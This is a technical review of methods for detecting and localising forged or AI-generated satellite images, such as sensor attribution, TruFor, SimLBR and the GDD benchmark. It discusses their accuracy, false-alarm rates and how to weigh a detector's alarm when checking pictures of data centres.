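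Cannas, Baireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Source Attribution for Panchromatic Satellite Imagery*, first tested whether a neural network could identify which satellite took an image. They used about 3,000 greyscale images from five satellites: GeoEye-1, QuickBird and WorldView-1, 2 and 3. The network was right 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It misclassified about 12% of GeoEye-1 images as WorldView-3 and 10% as WorldView-2. When they left WorldView-3 out, accuracy on the remaining four satellites rose to 94%. They concluded that the task was harder than identifying an ordinary camera.

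An analyst could use such a network to check whether an image came from the satellite named in its caption. But at 83% accuracy, a mismatch would justify little more than asking the supplier for the original file.

The researchers also tested whether the software could detect that an image came from a satellite it had not been trained on. They trained ten copies of the network from different random starting points and measured how much their answers differed. If all ten gave the same satellite, the software used that answer; otherwise, it labelled the satellite unknown. The AUC for separating unknown satellites from known ones ranged from 0.73, when WorldView-1 was the unknown, to 0.89, when it was WorldView-3.

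In *Panchromatic Imagery Copy-paste Localization Through Data-driven Sensor Attribution* (2022), Cannas, Horvàth and colleagues used satellite recognition to find pasted regions. Their method divides an image into overlapping patches of 128 by 128 pixels, and a network estimates how likely each patch is to have come from each satellite. The method then averages these estimates over the whole image and measures how far each patch's estimates are from the average. Suppose there are three possible satellites, the genuine patches give estimates of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the pasted patches, a sixteenth of the total, give (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The genuine patches are then 0.06 from the average and the pasted ones 0.93, so the pasted region stands out on a map of these distances. The actual method combines five networks, each trained on a different subset of satellites.

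To make their test forgeries more plausible, the researchers pasted in the same type of terrain from another satellite, such as city onto city, and then blurred, resized or warped the pasted area. In the main test of 3,750 forgeries, each pasted area was 256 pixels wide. The localisation AUC was between 0.927 and 0.991 depending on the satellite, and 0.963 for urban scenes. AUC overstates how well detectors perform when few pixels are forged, although here a sixteenth of each image was forged.

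Cannas and colleagues report that their method outperforms more sophisticated tools made for ordinary photographs. Averaged over the five satellites, it scored 0.970, barely ahead of Splicebuster (0.969) and further ahead of Noiseprint (0.946), two of those tools. On urban scenes, which most resemble a data centre, Splicebuster was slightly ahead with 0.970.

These results also cast some doubt on the claim, common in this literature, that such tools fail on satellite images. On the colour images of Slovenia, Noiseprint's precision-recall score for 256-pixel objects was 0.078, barely above guessing, and Splicebuster's was 0.485. These results differ from the greyscale ones partly because the measures were different. The greyscale images were also uncompressed, so they probably kept more of the sensor's traces. An analyst with an uncompressed greyscale original therefore has some reason to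 try Splicebuster.

The 2022 method appears to be less accurate on harder forgeries. The researchers made another 22,500 forgeries with more kinds of editing and with pasted areas as small as 128 pixels wide. Abady and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, list the method's average AUC as 0.857, which may be the result on this second set.

Researchers have also adapted a technique that identifies individual cameras by small, fixed differences in sensitivity across the image sensor. In *Pushbroom Satellite Source Identification Using PRNU*, Serfaty, Gardella and colleagues extract a one-dimensional reference signal for each of a satellite's detectors and compare it with a segment of the image in question. A few Sentinel-2 images were enough to build a reliable reference signal. Orthorectification moves and blends pixels, so the signal would probably be harder to find in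 a finished map product.

### From giant clouds to cooling towers

The pixel widths in these tests correspond to very different sizes on the ground.

| Width in pixels | Landsat (30 m) | Sentinel-2 (10 m) | Commercial image (30 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 480 m | 160 m | 4.8 m |
| 32 | 960 m | 320 m | 9.6 m |
| 64 | 1.9 km | 640 m | 19 m |
| 128 | 3.8 km | 1.3 km | 38 m |
| 256 | 7.7 km | 2.6 km | 77 m |

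The "small" aeroplanes in the 2018 test were therefore almost a kilometre wide, so an analyst could reject them by eye. Their size doesn't invalidate the test, because the detector responds to patterns of pixel values and has no information about real sizes. But the test is weak evidence of how well the detector would find forgeries that a person might believe.

If detection depended only on an object's size in pixels, an analyst could read the expected performance on a data centre from the earlier tables. At 30-centimetre resolution, the fans of one cooling tower at Google's Omaha site would measure about 18 by 37 pixels. Their area would be between those of the 16-pixel and 32-pixel objects, for which the deep belief network's detection scores were 0.582 and 0.685. At 50-centimetre resolution, the fans would cover a slightly smaller area than the smallest object in the test. A fake data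 hall 77 metres wide would correspond to the largest objects, which the detectors found much more reliably.

The scenery also matters, and data centres are probably harder for these detectors than natural landscapes. Mas Montserrat and colleagues think their approach suits overhead images because these tend to look alike, and give mountain regions as an example. A 64-pixel patch of Slovenian forest at 10-metre resolution may well look like thousands of others. At 30-centimetre resolution, a 64-pixel patch is 19 metres across and might contain half a chiller, a truck, a cable trench or the corner of a roof. If the training images mostly showed farmland and forest, a row of genuine fans could look more anomalous than anything else in the image.

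Forgers also erase things, but the tests on Landsat and Slovenian images only included forgeries that added an object. Suppose a forger removes a cooling tower and fills the gap with pale roof. A plain roof is easy for a network to compress and rebuild, so a detector that measures rebuilding error would probably give the filled area a low anomaly score. The genuine towers beside it, with their fans, pipes and hard shadows, could score higher. The same problem could affect the PixelCNN ensemble, because the next pixel of a plain roof is easy to predict. Mas Montserrat and colleagues mention earlier research that corrects for an image's complexity, but their own detector doesn't make that correction.

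### Content from the same sensor

In the 2018 study, Yarlagadda and colleagues defined a forgery as content from a different device, such as a picture of a plane taken with an ordinary camera. That made detection easier, because images from an ordinary camera differ from satellite images in noise, sharpness and compression. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* describes such mixtures as powerful forensic clues. The 2018 results may therefore show mainly that the detector can tell camera pixels from Landsat pixels.

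The easiest way to add a convincing turbine to an image of a data centre is to copy one already there, so a forger would have little reason to use an ordinary camera. If the forger doesn't resize or rotate the copy, its pixels have the same noise and processing as the genuine ones. Any patch wholly inside a large copied area would exactly match a genuine part of the image, so the 2018 detector would give both the same score. A copied cooling tower is smaller than a patch, so the patches covering it would include its edges. The detector could then respond only to an unnatural break at the edge or an odd combination of objects, and a careful forger would blend the edge.

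Content from another image by the same satellite is an intermediate case. The two images may differ in viewing angle, haze and resampling, and these differences could leave traces. The 2022 sensor-attribution method isn't designed to detect those traces. It detects content from a second satellite, and all its test forgeries combined images from two satellites. A forger who combined two WorldView-3 images could avoid producing the signal it relies on.

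No sensor recorded generated content, so in principle a one-class detector could detect that the generated area lacks a real sensor's traces, even without examples from that generator. *A One-Class Classifier for the Detection of GAN Manipulated Multi-Spectral Satellite Images* (2023) applied this idea to images with many wavelength bands, which give a forger more to get right. But a GAN from that period does not represent well the tools available to forgers in 2026. Researchers have since proposed new test sets of forged satellite images, including *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) and *GDD* (2026). The scores in the tables above predate both and are best treated as historical results.

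### Genuine images that look anomalous

The 2018 detector was trained on images from one Landsat satellite. An unaltered image from a new commercial satellite would have different noise, sharpness and colours, and feature vectors from every part of it could fall outside the boundary. The anomaly map would then flag the whole image, so the analyst could not use it to check the turbines.

New processing can have the same effect even when the satellite stays the same. Many satellites record brightness at 2,048 levels or more, while an ordinary picture file has 256. If the provider spreads all 2,048 levels evenly over the 256, each step in the picture covers eight of the sensor's levels. If it brightens a dark scene by using only the lowest 512 levels, each step covers two. Sensor noise of four levels would then span half a step in the first version and two steps in the second. A detector trained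 on images processed the first way might treat the second version as a forgery, although both are genuine.

In *Enhancement Strategies For Copy-Paste Generation & Localization in RGB Satellite Imagery*, Cannas, Bestagini and Tubaro (2023) found that this kind of adjustment to colour images can help a detector find pasted areas by strengthening the traces that identify a satellite, but that a forger could also use it to hide those areas. Before running a detector, an analyst therefore needs to know how the provider adjusted the image, and should use the least processed version available.

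Some methods are less exposed to this problem because they compare each part of an image with the rest of it. The 2022 method measures each patch's distance from the average, so no patch stands out if the whole image is equally unfamiliar. But a forger can paste in a turbine and then blur, shrink and recompress the whole picture to make its parts more alike. A screenshot may have much the same effect by accident. Analysts can also mistake a genuine mosaic for a forgery. If a provider joined images from WorldView-2 and WorldView-3 along a seam through the site, the software could correctly detect two satellites and lead the analyst to conclude that half the picture was forged.

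Detectors are usually retrained to handle images from an unfamiliar satellite. Cannas, Bestagini and Tubaro (2022) report in *Sat U-Net* that a detector combining several methods, trained on images from one satellite, needed only light retraining on a few images from another. Retraining a one-class detector should be even simpler because it requires only genuine images. Yarlagadda and colleagues used 30 such images, and Horváth and colleagues used 98.

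An analyst who monitors data centres could therefore buy a few dozen images of such sites directly from one provider, all taken by the same satellite and processed the same way, and train a detector on them. The images should include sites under construction, or the detector may flag every new trench. The analyst would also need to set aside some images for testing and make forgeries from them by copying a turbine, erasing a cooling tower and filling a gap with a current image generator. Running the detector on the forgeries and the unaltered originals would show how many forgeries it catches and how many genuine images it wrongly flags. Even a good result would apply only to that satellite, that processing and those kinds of forgery.

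## Detectors trained on forgeries and tested on unfamiliar ones

A good supervised detector, trained on both forged and genuine images, is now right about 99% of the time on forgeries made the same way as its training examples. Scores are much lower in tests with generators, image sources and edits that were not in the training set, and these tests are a better guide to how the detector would handle a suspicious picture of a data centre.

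### A linear classifier on frozen features

One of the simplest modern detectors attaches a very small classifier to a very large network that has already been trained. *GDD*, a preprint from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government research centre, describes one built on DINOv3, which Meta trained on about 1.7 billion web images. DINOv3 turns each image into a list of about a thousand numbers, called features, that summarise its content and texture. The researchers froze the network, leaving its internal settings unchanged, and trained only the classifier.

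The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−sum))

Suppose the classifier used only two features, with values of 0.5 and −1.2, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −1. The sum would be 1 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2 and the score 0.77. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would call the image synthetic. The training penalty would be −ln(0.77) = 0.26 if the image were labelled synthetic and −ln(0.23) = 1.47 if it were labelled genuine. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average penalty.

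According to *SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026), detectors often learn the small pixel-level flaws of the generator in their training set, then classify anything without those flaws as genuine. Freezing the network is meant to prevent this. A classifier on a frozen network has less opportunity to learn those flaws because it can only reweight features that DINOv3 already computes.

### How TruFor marks edited pixels

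An analyst needs localisation to find which turbine someone added to an image. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) presents a widely used localisation tool designed for ordinary photographs.

TruFor first computes a noise fingerprint, an array the same size as the image that brings out faint traces of the camera and of later editing. Guillaro and colleagues trained the network that computes this fingerprint only on real images. An encoder then analyses the image and the fingerprint together, and two decoders use the result to produce an anomaly map and a confidence map. The anomaly map records how much each pixel departs from its surroundings, and the confidence map estimates how reliable each of those values is. A classifier then uses both maps to compute one integrity score for the whole image.

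Suppose someone pastes a cooling tower into an image, and the anomaly map assigns 0.9 to both the tower and an overexposed white roof. An overexposed area has almost no noise, so an anomaly there means little. If the confidence map assigns 0.9 to the tower and 0.2 to the roof, the roof should affect the final score much less. In an unaltered image, the anomaly map contains only random statistical oddities, and Guillaro and colleagues advise users to discard it. An analyst should therefore read the integrity score first and look at the map only if the score indicates a forgery.

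Researchers had trained networks on forged satellite images before. Bartusiak, Yarlagadda and colleagues (2022), in *Splicing Detection And Localization In Satellite Imagery Using Conditional GANs*, trained one network to draw the mask of the pasted area and a second to distinguish its masks from correct ones. The system separated forged from genuine images perfectly (AUC 1.000), but the test had only 78 images, 15 of them genuine. The test forgeries came from the same Landsat collection as the training examples and differed from them mainly in size. *HRFNet* (Niloy, Bhaumik and Woo, 2023) combines a small network that processes the full-resolution image with a deeper one that processes a shrunken copy. Its AUC was 0.874 on another set of satellite images with pasted objects, compared with 0.835 for the best competitor, a tool made for ordinary photographs. Neither group tested its network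 on a second dataset, so both results are now mainly of historical interest.

### The datasets and their faults

Most recent datasets use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps to make an image. *RSFAKE-1M* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these datasets, with 50,000 images from each of ten diffusion models. The table compares it with four others.

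| Dataset | Forged images | How they were made | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSI | 4,032 | One GAN | Poor image quality, one generator |
| DM-AER | About 1,000,000 | One GAN | One generator, one source of genuine images |
| RSFAKE-1M | 500,000 | Ten diffusion models | One source of genuine images, no masks for inpainted areas |
| FLDCF | 8,350 | Two inpainting programs | Unrealistic edits in random places |
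| fmow-fake-small | 30 | Splicing and one inpainting model | Very few images |

All the genuine images in RSFAKE-1M are crops from Functional Map of the World (fMoW), a public collection of over a million satellite images. The captions used to generate most of the fakes came from a different collection, so the genuine and fake halves may also differ in scenery and processing. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognising fMoW images. *SFNet* (2025) describes another dataset, made by giving Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early diffusion model, text descriptions of aerial images of two German towns.

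FLDCF has masks, but its inpainting programs were meant to restore what had been there before. A detector trained on it learns to find filled areas where little has visibly changed, whereas someone forging an image of a data centre would want to add or remove something.

The Oak Ridge group's first attempt at a dataset, described in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, is more realistic but tiny. It has ten images with random squares pasted in, ten with objects such as cars and buildings placed by hand, and ten with inpainting, so one extra miss changes the detection rate for a given kind of forgery by ten percentage points. The researchers recommend using the set for testing, not training.

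Plain accuracy is misleading on DM-AER because only about 10.7% of its images are genuine. Tan and colleagues tested Geo-DefakeHop, a detector for satellite images, on several datasets. After training on FSI, it was right 100% of the time on FSI but 10.66% of the time on DM-AER, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The detector had probably labelled almost every DM-AER image genuine, which would give an accuracy of about 10.7%.

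A test set made up mostly of forgeries can make a detector look better than it is. Tan and colleagues trained the same standard network separately on each dataset. The version trained on RSFAKE-1M was right 83% of the time on DM-AER, but a program that called every image forged would have been right 89% of the time. Tan and colleagues conclude that training on RSFAKE-1M generally gives better results on other datasets. That version did have the highest average across their five test sets, including its own, at 73%, but the version trained on FLDCF averaged 72% with about 1% as many training images.

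The variety of a detector's training images seems to matter more than their number. Using RSFAKE-1M, Tan and colleagues trained the same network separately on equal numbers of images from each generator. The version trained on the text-only form of GeoSynth was 99.99% accurate on that generator's images but 50.02% accurate on DiffusionSat-512's, no better than guessing. The version trained on RSPaint, an inpainting model, averaged 91% across all ten generators but was only 57% accurate on DiffusionSat-512.

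### What GDD contains

The Oak Ridge researchers built the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset, or GDD, to measure this kind of failure. It has 18,410 images: 8,500 genuine, 7,500 fully synthetic and 2,410 locally manipulated. The three detection tests differ in how much of their material is unfamiliar to the detector.

| Test | Genuine images | Fully synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar ("in-domain") | 750 from fMoW, Million-AID and xBD | 750 from DiffusionSat, R3GAN, NeDS and two versions of Flux 2 |
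| New generators ("cross-generator") | 1,000 from the same three sources | 1,000 from RSPaint, GeoSynth and Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| New generators and new sources ("cross-domain") | 1,000 from OrbitalNet, DOTA and INRIA | 1,000 from the same three new generators |

The detectors were trained on 5,000 genuine and 5,000 synthetic images from the sources and generators in the table's first row. The last two tests must share the same 1,000 synthetic images, because otherwise the dataset's total would not be 18,410. Any difference between a detector's scores on those two tests must therefore come from the genuine images.

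These pictures are much more like images of data centres than the Landsat and Sentinel images used in earlier tests. Many come from the commercial satellites WorldView-2, WorldView-3, GeoEye-1 and QuickBird-2, and INRIA consists of aerial photographs with 30-centimetre pixels. OrbitalNet's pixels are 30 to 60 centimetres wide, close to the 50 centimetres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends for data-centre equipment. The generators are also fairly recent, but they don't include Google's Nano Banana, the model behind the withdrawn Google Earth tool.

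### Scores on another dataset

The researchers compared their linear classifier with four published detectors. UnivFD, AIDE and Co-SPY use features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. AIDE and Co-SPY also measure fine texture. SimLBR uses DINOv3. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Trained and tested on RSFAKE-1M | Trained on RSFAKE-1M, tested on GDD | Trained and tested on GDD | Trained on GDD, tested on RSFAKE-1M |
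|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Co-SPY | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Linear classifier | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| SimLBR | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| UnivFD | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

After training on RSFAKE-1M, AIDE misclassified one image in fifty on that dataset and about one in three on GDD. When trained on GDD instead, it scored only 0.61 on RSFAKE-1M. SimLBR performed best on the unfamiliar dataset in both cases.

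*GDD* reports that training on its dataset gives the best results on other datasets, and the evidence supports this. The five detectors averaged 0.71 on the other datasets after training on GDD and 0.63 after training on RSFAKE-1M, which has over fifty times as many images. *GDD* also describes its dataset as the hardest test set for detectors trained elsewhere, but the evidence for this is weak, because those detectors averaged 0.61 on GDD and 0.62 on RSFAKE-1M.

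Training on satellite images did not always help. A version of AIDE trained on ordinary photographs and fakes from ProGAN, an older generator, scored 0.80 on GDD's familiar test, compared with 0.68 for a version trained on RSFAKE-1M. But when Tan and colleagues tested a ProGAN-trained AIDE on RSFAKE-1M, it was right only 50% of the time. An analyst can't infer from one good result that a detector will work on a different set of images.

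### New generators and new sources

The researchers then put the GDD-trained versions through all three GDD tests. Each cell gives the share of genuine images that the detector passed, then the share of synthetic images it caught.

| Detector | Familiar | New generators | New generators and new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Co-SPY | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.54 / 0.83 |
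| Linear classifier | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.72 |
| SimLBR | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| UnivFD | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.72 |

AIDE's overall accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the fakes came from new generators, and to 0.81 when the genuine images came from new sources too. The first drop came almost entirely from missed fakes and the second from false alarms. AIDE flagged as fake about 2% of the genuine images from familiar sources and 18% of those from new ones.

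Detection rates varied widely between generators. The linear classifier caught 324 of the 333 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, many of which had obvious flaws such as unnatural symmetry and grids of tiny buildings. It caught only 101 of the 333 from RSPaint. Co-SPY caught the most RSPaint images of any detector, 192, but still missed more than two in five.

RSPaint is the most relevant of the three to data centres. It starts from a real satellite image and replaces a chosen area, guided by a picture of the desired object. In this test the researchers used its entire output, so every pixel was synthetic, but the scene stayed close to a real one. Someone adding turbines to a real image of Memphis would probably work in a similar way. Among the familiar generators, the hardest images to detect came mostly from NeDS, which simulates disaster damage to real places. These detectors seem to have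 more trouble with generators that modify real scenes than with those that invent a scene from a caption.

False alarms also varied by source. Co-SPY flagged 272 of the 333 genuine OrbitalNet images, AIDE flagged 100 and the linear classifier flagged 40. OrbitalNet's images come from the same four satellites as those in fMoW and xBD, which the detectors had trained on. An analyst therefore can't assume that a detector will work on a new image just because it trained on images from the same satellite, since the processing and the scene also matter.

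The genuine images that detectors struggled with most included cloudy, low-contrast and greyscale scenes, and landscapes without buildings or trees. The easiest were sharp, detailed images of things such as vehicles, boats and sports courts. A finished data centre with a busy car park might be relatively easy to recognise as genuine, but a bare construction site, such as Ajman in October 2024, looks more like the images that detectors wrongly flagged.

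Because low contrast seemed to cause false alarms, the researchers increased the contrast of the OrbitalNet images and reran three of the detectors. AIDE's false alarms fell from 100 to 81 and SimLBR's from 87 to 63, but the linear classifier's rose from 40 to 44. The test used only genuine images, so it doesn't show whether higher contrast would also make the detectors miss more fakes.

### SimLBR and the boundary around real images

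Dhakal and colleagues designed SimLBR to catch fakes from generators that didn't exist when it was trained. They argue that generators change constantly while real images change little, so a detector should draw a tight boundary around real images and call everything outside it fake. One-class detectors follow the same principle, but SimLBR also uses synthetic images to set the boundary. In their own comparison, a one-class method using the same DINOv3 features did substantially worse than SimLBR.

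During training, SimLBR mixes the features of a genuine image with those of a synthetic one and labels the mixture synthetic:

mixed feature = α × genuine feature + (1 − α) × synthetic feature

SimLBR picks α, the genuine share of the mixture, at random between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose one feature is about 2 for genuine training images and about 6 for synthetic ones. An ordinary classifier could separate them without error by putting its boundary at 4, but an image from a new generator with a value of 3.5 would then pass as genuine. With α at 0.8, the mixture has a value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. To classify the mixture as synthetic, SimLBR has to move the boundary below 2.8, so it also classifies the new generator's image as synthetic.

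Dhakal and colleagues tested the idea on RSFAKE-1M, training their detector, SimLBR, on two versions of DiffusionSat and testing it on all ten generators. With the mixing, it caught 79% of the synthetic images, up from 48% without it, and still passed 99% of the genuine ones. After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SimLBR reached 86% accuracy on Chameleon, a difficult set of AI-generated pictures that had fooled people, compared with 63% for the best earlier detector.

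In the example above, a genuine image from an unfamiliar source might have a value of 3. The ordinary classifier would pass it, but SimLBR would label it synthetic. The RSFAKE-1M test couldn't reveal this problem because all its genuine images came from fMoW, in both training and testing. On GDD, the share of genuine images that SimLBR passed fell from 0.93 for familiar sources to 0.79 for new ones. (The preprint's separate counts for each source work out to 0.77.) The researchers attribute the drop to the tight boundary, since satellite images vary with the sensor and the processing. Dhakal and colleagues had acknowledged that SimLBR relies on real images staying fairly stable, and left other cases to future work.

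The problem got worse when the detectors used Meta's version of DINOv3 trained on 493 million satellite images. With it, SimLBR accepted 95% of the genuine images from familiar sources but only 45% of those from new ones. The linear classifier also lost accuracy on new sources. The Oak Ridge researchers suggest that the greater variety of web images produces features that carry over better to new sources.

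Arndt, Dias and Lunga worked on both GDD and SimLBR, so they had an interest in SimLBR's results. But the drop in performance on new sources is easier to believe because it counts against their own detector.

### Locating local edits

Every fake in the three GDD detection tests came entirely from a generative model, so none of the scores covers a real image with one turbine added. A detector that catches fully generated images might miss such a small edit, because nearly all of the picture would still be genuine.

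The researchers tested local edits separately, and only for localisation. They pasted in random squares and recognisable objects from another image or from elsewhere in the same one. They also inpainted areas with RSPaint. In some images they pasted only the generated area back into the original, and in others they kept RSPaint's whole output. They blended the edges of the pasted objects and inpainted areas into the background.

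The table gives pixel F1 at a threshold of 0.5 for marking a pixel as changed. The researchers also report higher scores that use the best threshold for each image, but an analyst would need the correct mask to find that threshold.

| Tool and training | F1 on FLDCF | F1 on GDD |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor as published | 0.486 | 0.620 |
| MMFusion, a related tool, as published | 0.454 | 0.578 |
| TruFor trained on FLDCF | 0.951 | 0.266 |
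| TruFor trained on GDD | 0.411 | 0.795 |

After training on FLDCF, TruFor marked that dataset's edits almost perfectly but did much worse on GDD than the published version of the detector. Training on GDD instead raised its GDD score to 0.795 but lowered its FLDCF score from 0.486 to 0.411.

TruFor scored 0.620 on GDD without any training on that dataset. This is another sign that tools made for ordinary photographs can partly work on satellite images, although Horvath writes in *Manipulation Detection and Localization for Satellite Imagery* that they tend to fail. TruFor's result also depends heavily on the type of edit.

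| Edit | Published TruFor | TruFor trained on GDD |
|---|---|---|
| Random square from another image | 0.823 | 0.867 |
| Object from another image | 0.689 | 0.824 |
| Random square from the same image | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| Object from the same image | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Inpainted area pasted into the original | 0.684 | 0.890 |
| Inpainting model's whole output | 0.354 | 0.747 |

After training, TruFor was worst at locating objects copied within the same image, with an average F1 of 0.641 over 83 images. For a copied cooling tower of 670 pixels, that score would mean about 430 pixels marked correctly and 240 marked in the wrong place, if TruFor marked as many pixels as the forger had changed. Because the score is an average, TruFor may have found some objects completely and missed others.

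Forgeries that keep the inpainting model's whole output are also difficult for detectors because the correct mask covers only the area the forger meant to change, but the model has rewritten every pixel. The original noise may be gone from the whole image, leaving little contrast between that area and its surroundings. Google Earth's image tool may have produced pictures of this kind, since it began with a real view and returned a new image.

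The type of edit mattered more than its size, except when the researchers kept the whole output. In that case, the published TruFor found larger edits more easily. This is more encouraging for detecting edits to small equipment than the one-class results, in which scores fell steeply as objects got smaller.

The F1 of 0.795 applies only to familiar conditions. All the edited test images came from fMoW and Million-AID, which also supplied the training images, and all the inpainting in both sets was done with RSPaint. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested localisation on new sources or new kinds of manipulation. The score is also an average over edited images alone, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how often TruFor would mark a genuine turbine as forged.

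### Compression, resizing and sharpening

Images that circulate online have usually been processed several times. Dhakal and colleagues measured how JPEG compression and blur affect detectors, using ordinary photographs and fakes from 16 generators. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and most people would see no difference between the original and a copy saved at 95. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

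| Detector | Original | JPEG 95 | JPEG 75 | JPEG 50 | Mild blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 92.8 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 81.9 | 79.9 |
| PatchCraft | 89.3 | 72.5 | 69.4 | 67.8 | 76.0 | 72.3 |
| UnivFD | 78.4 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 61.2 |
| SimLBR | 88.4 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 73.5 | 88.0 | 86.3 |

AIDE lost 17 percentage points at compression quality 95 and only another 6 between 95 and 50. Even compression that nobody would notice removed much of what it relied on. SimLBR lost little at first but 15 points by quality 50. These figures don't distinguish missed fakes from false alarms.

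There is less evidence for satellite images. Tan and colleagues shrank RSFAKE-1M's test images to 128 pixels square, compressed them at JPEG quality 65 or blurred them. The more images they trained their network on, the better it handled all three changes. They didn't test whether this held for another dataset.

Detectors can also lose detail when they resize images. To save memory, many networks shrink a large image to a fixed size before analysing it. Niloy and colleagues found that CFLNet, one of the tools they compared with HRFNet, was poor at locating very small forged objects, which they attribute to this shrinking. An image of one square kilometre at 30-centimetre resolution is about 3,300 pixels wide. Shrinking it to 224 pixels, the size that HRFNet's deeper network uses, makes each pixel about 4.5 metres wide. The fans of an Omaha cooling tower, which cover 5.5 by 11 metres, would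 then occupy about three pixels. This is another reason to crop the image to the equipment and keep it at full resolution.

Dhakal and colleagues, Tan and colleagues and the GDD researchers did not test screenshots. A screenshot can combine several of the changes above, because software rescales the picture to fit the screen and a social network may compress it when someone posts it. Accuracy could fall further than it did for any one change in the table, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a detector's published accuracy applies to screenshots.

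None of the three groups measured how AI sharpening by image vendors affects detection. A sharpening network estimates fine detail that the sensor didn't record, and it may leave traces like those of an image generator, so a detector might flag a genuine picture of a turbine yard. Sharpening could also hide an edit by making the noise more uniform across the image, as RSPaint may have done when it rewrote whole pictures.

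Forgers can also deliberately alter an image to get it past a detector, so scores from tests without such attempts may be too optimistic.

If a suspicious picture of a data centre exists only as a compressed copy, the analyst can take a genuine archive image of the same site, shrink and compress it to match, and run the same detector on both. If the detector also flags the archive image, its result for the suspicious one is weak evidence.

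## Turning a detector's score into a finding

To judge an alarm, the analyst needs the detector's false alarm rate on genuine images from the same satellite and provider as the suspicious one, with the same processing and compression. Measuring that rate takes many images, because passing a single genuine archive image of the site shows only that the detector doesn't flag everything. Published rates are a poor substitute because they differ so much between image sources. The table breaks down the false alarms in *GDD*'s hardest detection test, which combined new generators with new sources of genuine images.

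The likelihood ratio is the share of fakes that a detector flags divided by the share of genuine images it flags. A ratio of 6 means the detector is six times as likely to flag a fake image as a genuine one.

| Genuine images | Linear classifier: false alarms | Likelihood ratio | AIDE: false alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (aerial photographs) | 2 of 334 | 120 | 34 of 334 | 7.8 |
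| DOTA (satellite and aerial) | 25 of 333 | 9.5 | 46 of 333 | 5.7 |
| OrbitalNet (commercial satellites) | 40 of 333 | 6.0 | 100 of 333 | 2.6 |

An alarm from the linear classifier is twenty times stronger evidence of a fake when the image resembles INRIA's than when it resembles OrbitalNet's, although the software and the fakes are the same. The likelihood ratio of 120 for images like INRIA's is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.9%, which would lower the ratio to about 40.

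### How many genuine images to test

Measuring a one-class detector's false alarm rate takes more genuine images than the few dozen that may be enough to retrain it. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting no alarms in 300 genuine images would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An analyst who gets none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no alarms, dividing 3 by the number of images gives roughly this upper limit, which is nearly 10% for 30 images and 0.3% for 1,000. If the detector flags three of the 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

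This arithmetic assumes that the images are independent. An analyst who cuts 300 crops from ten captures doesn't have 300 independent tests, because haze in one capture could make the detector flag all thirty of its crops. It is better to use images from many dates and sites, including sites under construction, and to get them directly from the provider to keep out forgeries. Most residents' groups couldn't afford 300 commercial images, so they may have to accept a looser limit and say so.

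The analyst should also fix the threshold before running the detector on the suspicious picture. Someone who chooses it afterwards can get a positive result from almost any score, for example by setting the threshold at 0.6 after seeing a score of 0.62.

### What one alarm is worth

The chance that a flagged image is fake depends on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the images being checked, as well as on the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 images, of which 10 are fake, and the detectors perform as they did on *GDD*'s new sources. On those sources, AIDE correctly judged 82% of genuine images and 79% of fakes, and the linear classifier correctly judged 93% and 72%.

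| | AIDE | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, of 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Genuine images flagged, of 990 | 178 | 69 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4% | 9% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| Share of alarms that are right if half the images are fake | 81% | 91% |

The likelihood ratio connects the two starting points:

odds of a fake after an alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

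If 10 of 1,000 images are fake, the odds that any one of them is fake are 1 to 99. An alarm from AIDE multiplies those odds by 4.4, which makes the probability about 4%. If the odds start out even, the same alarm raises the probability to 81%. For half of all alarms to be right when one image in a hundred is fake, an alarm would have to multiply the odds by 99. A detector that caught 79% of fakes could then raise false alarms on at most 0.8% of genuine images. An analyst would need to run it on about 375 genuine images without a false alarm to show that its rate was that low.

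The analyst has to choose the starting odds that the picture is fake from what is known about it. One in a hundred may be too high for a file ordered directly from an established satellite company, while one in two may be reasonable for an anonymous post that appears during a dispute over permits.

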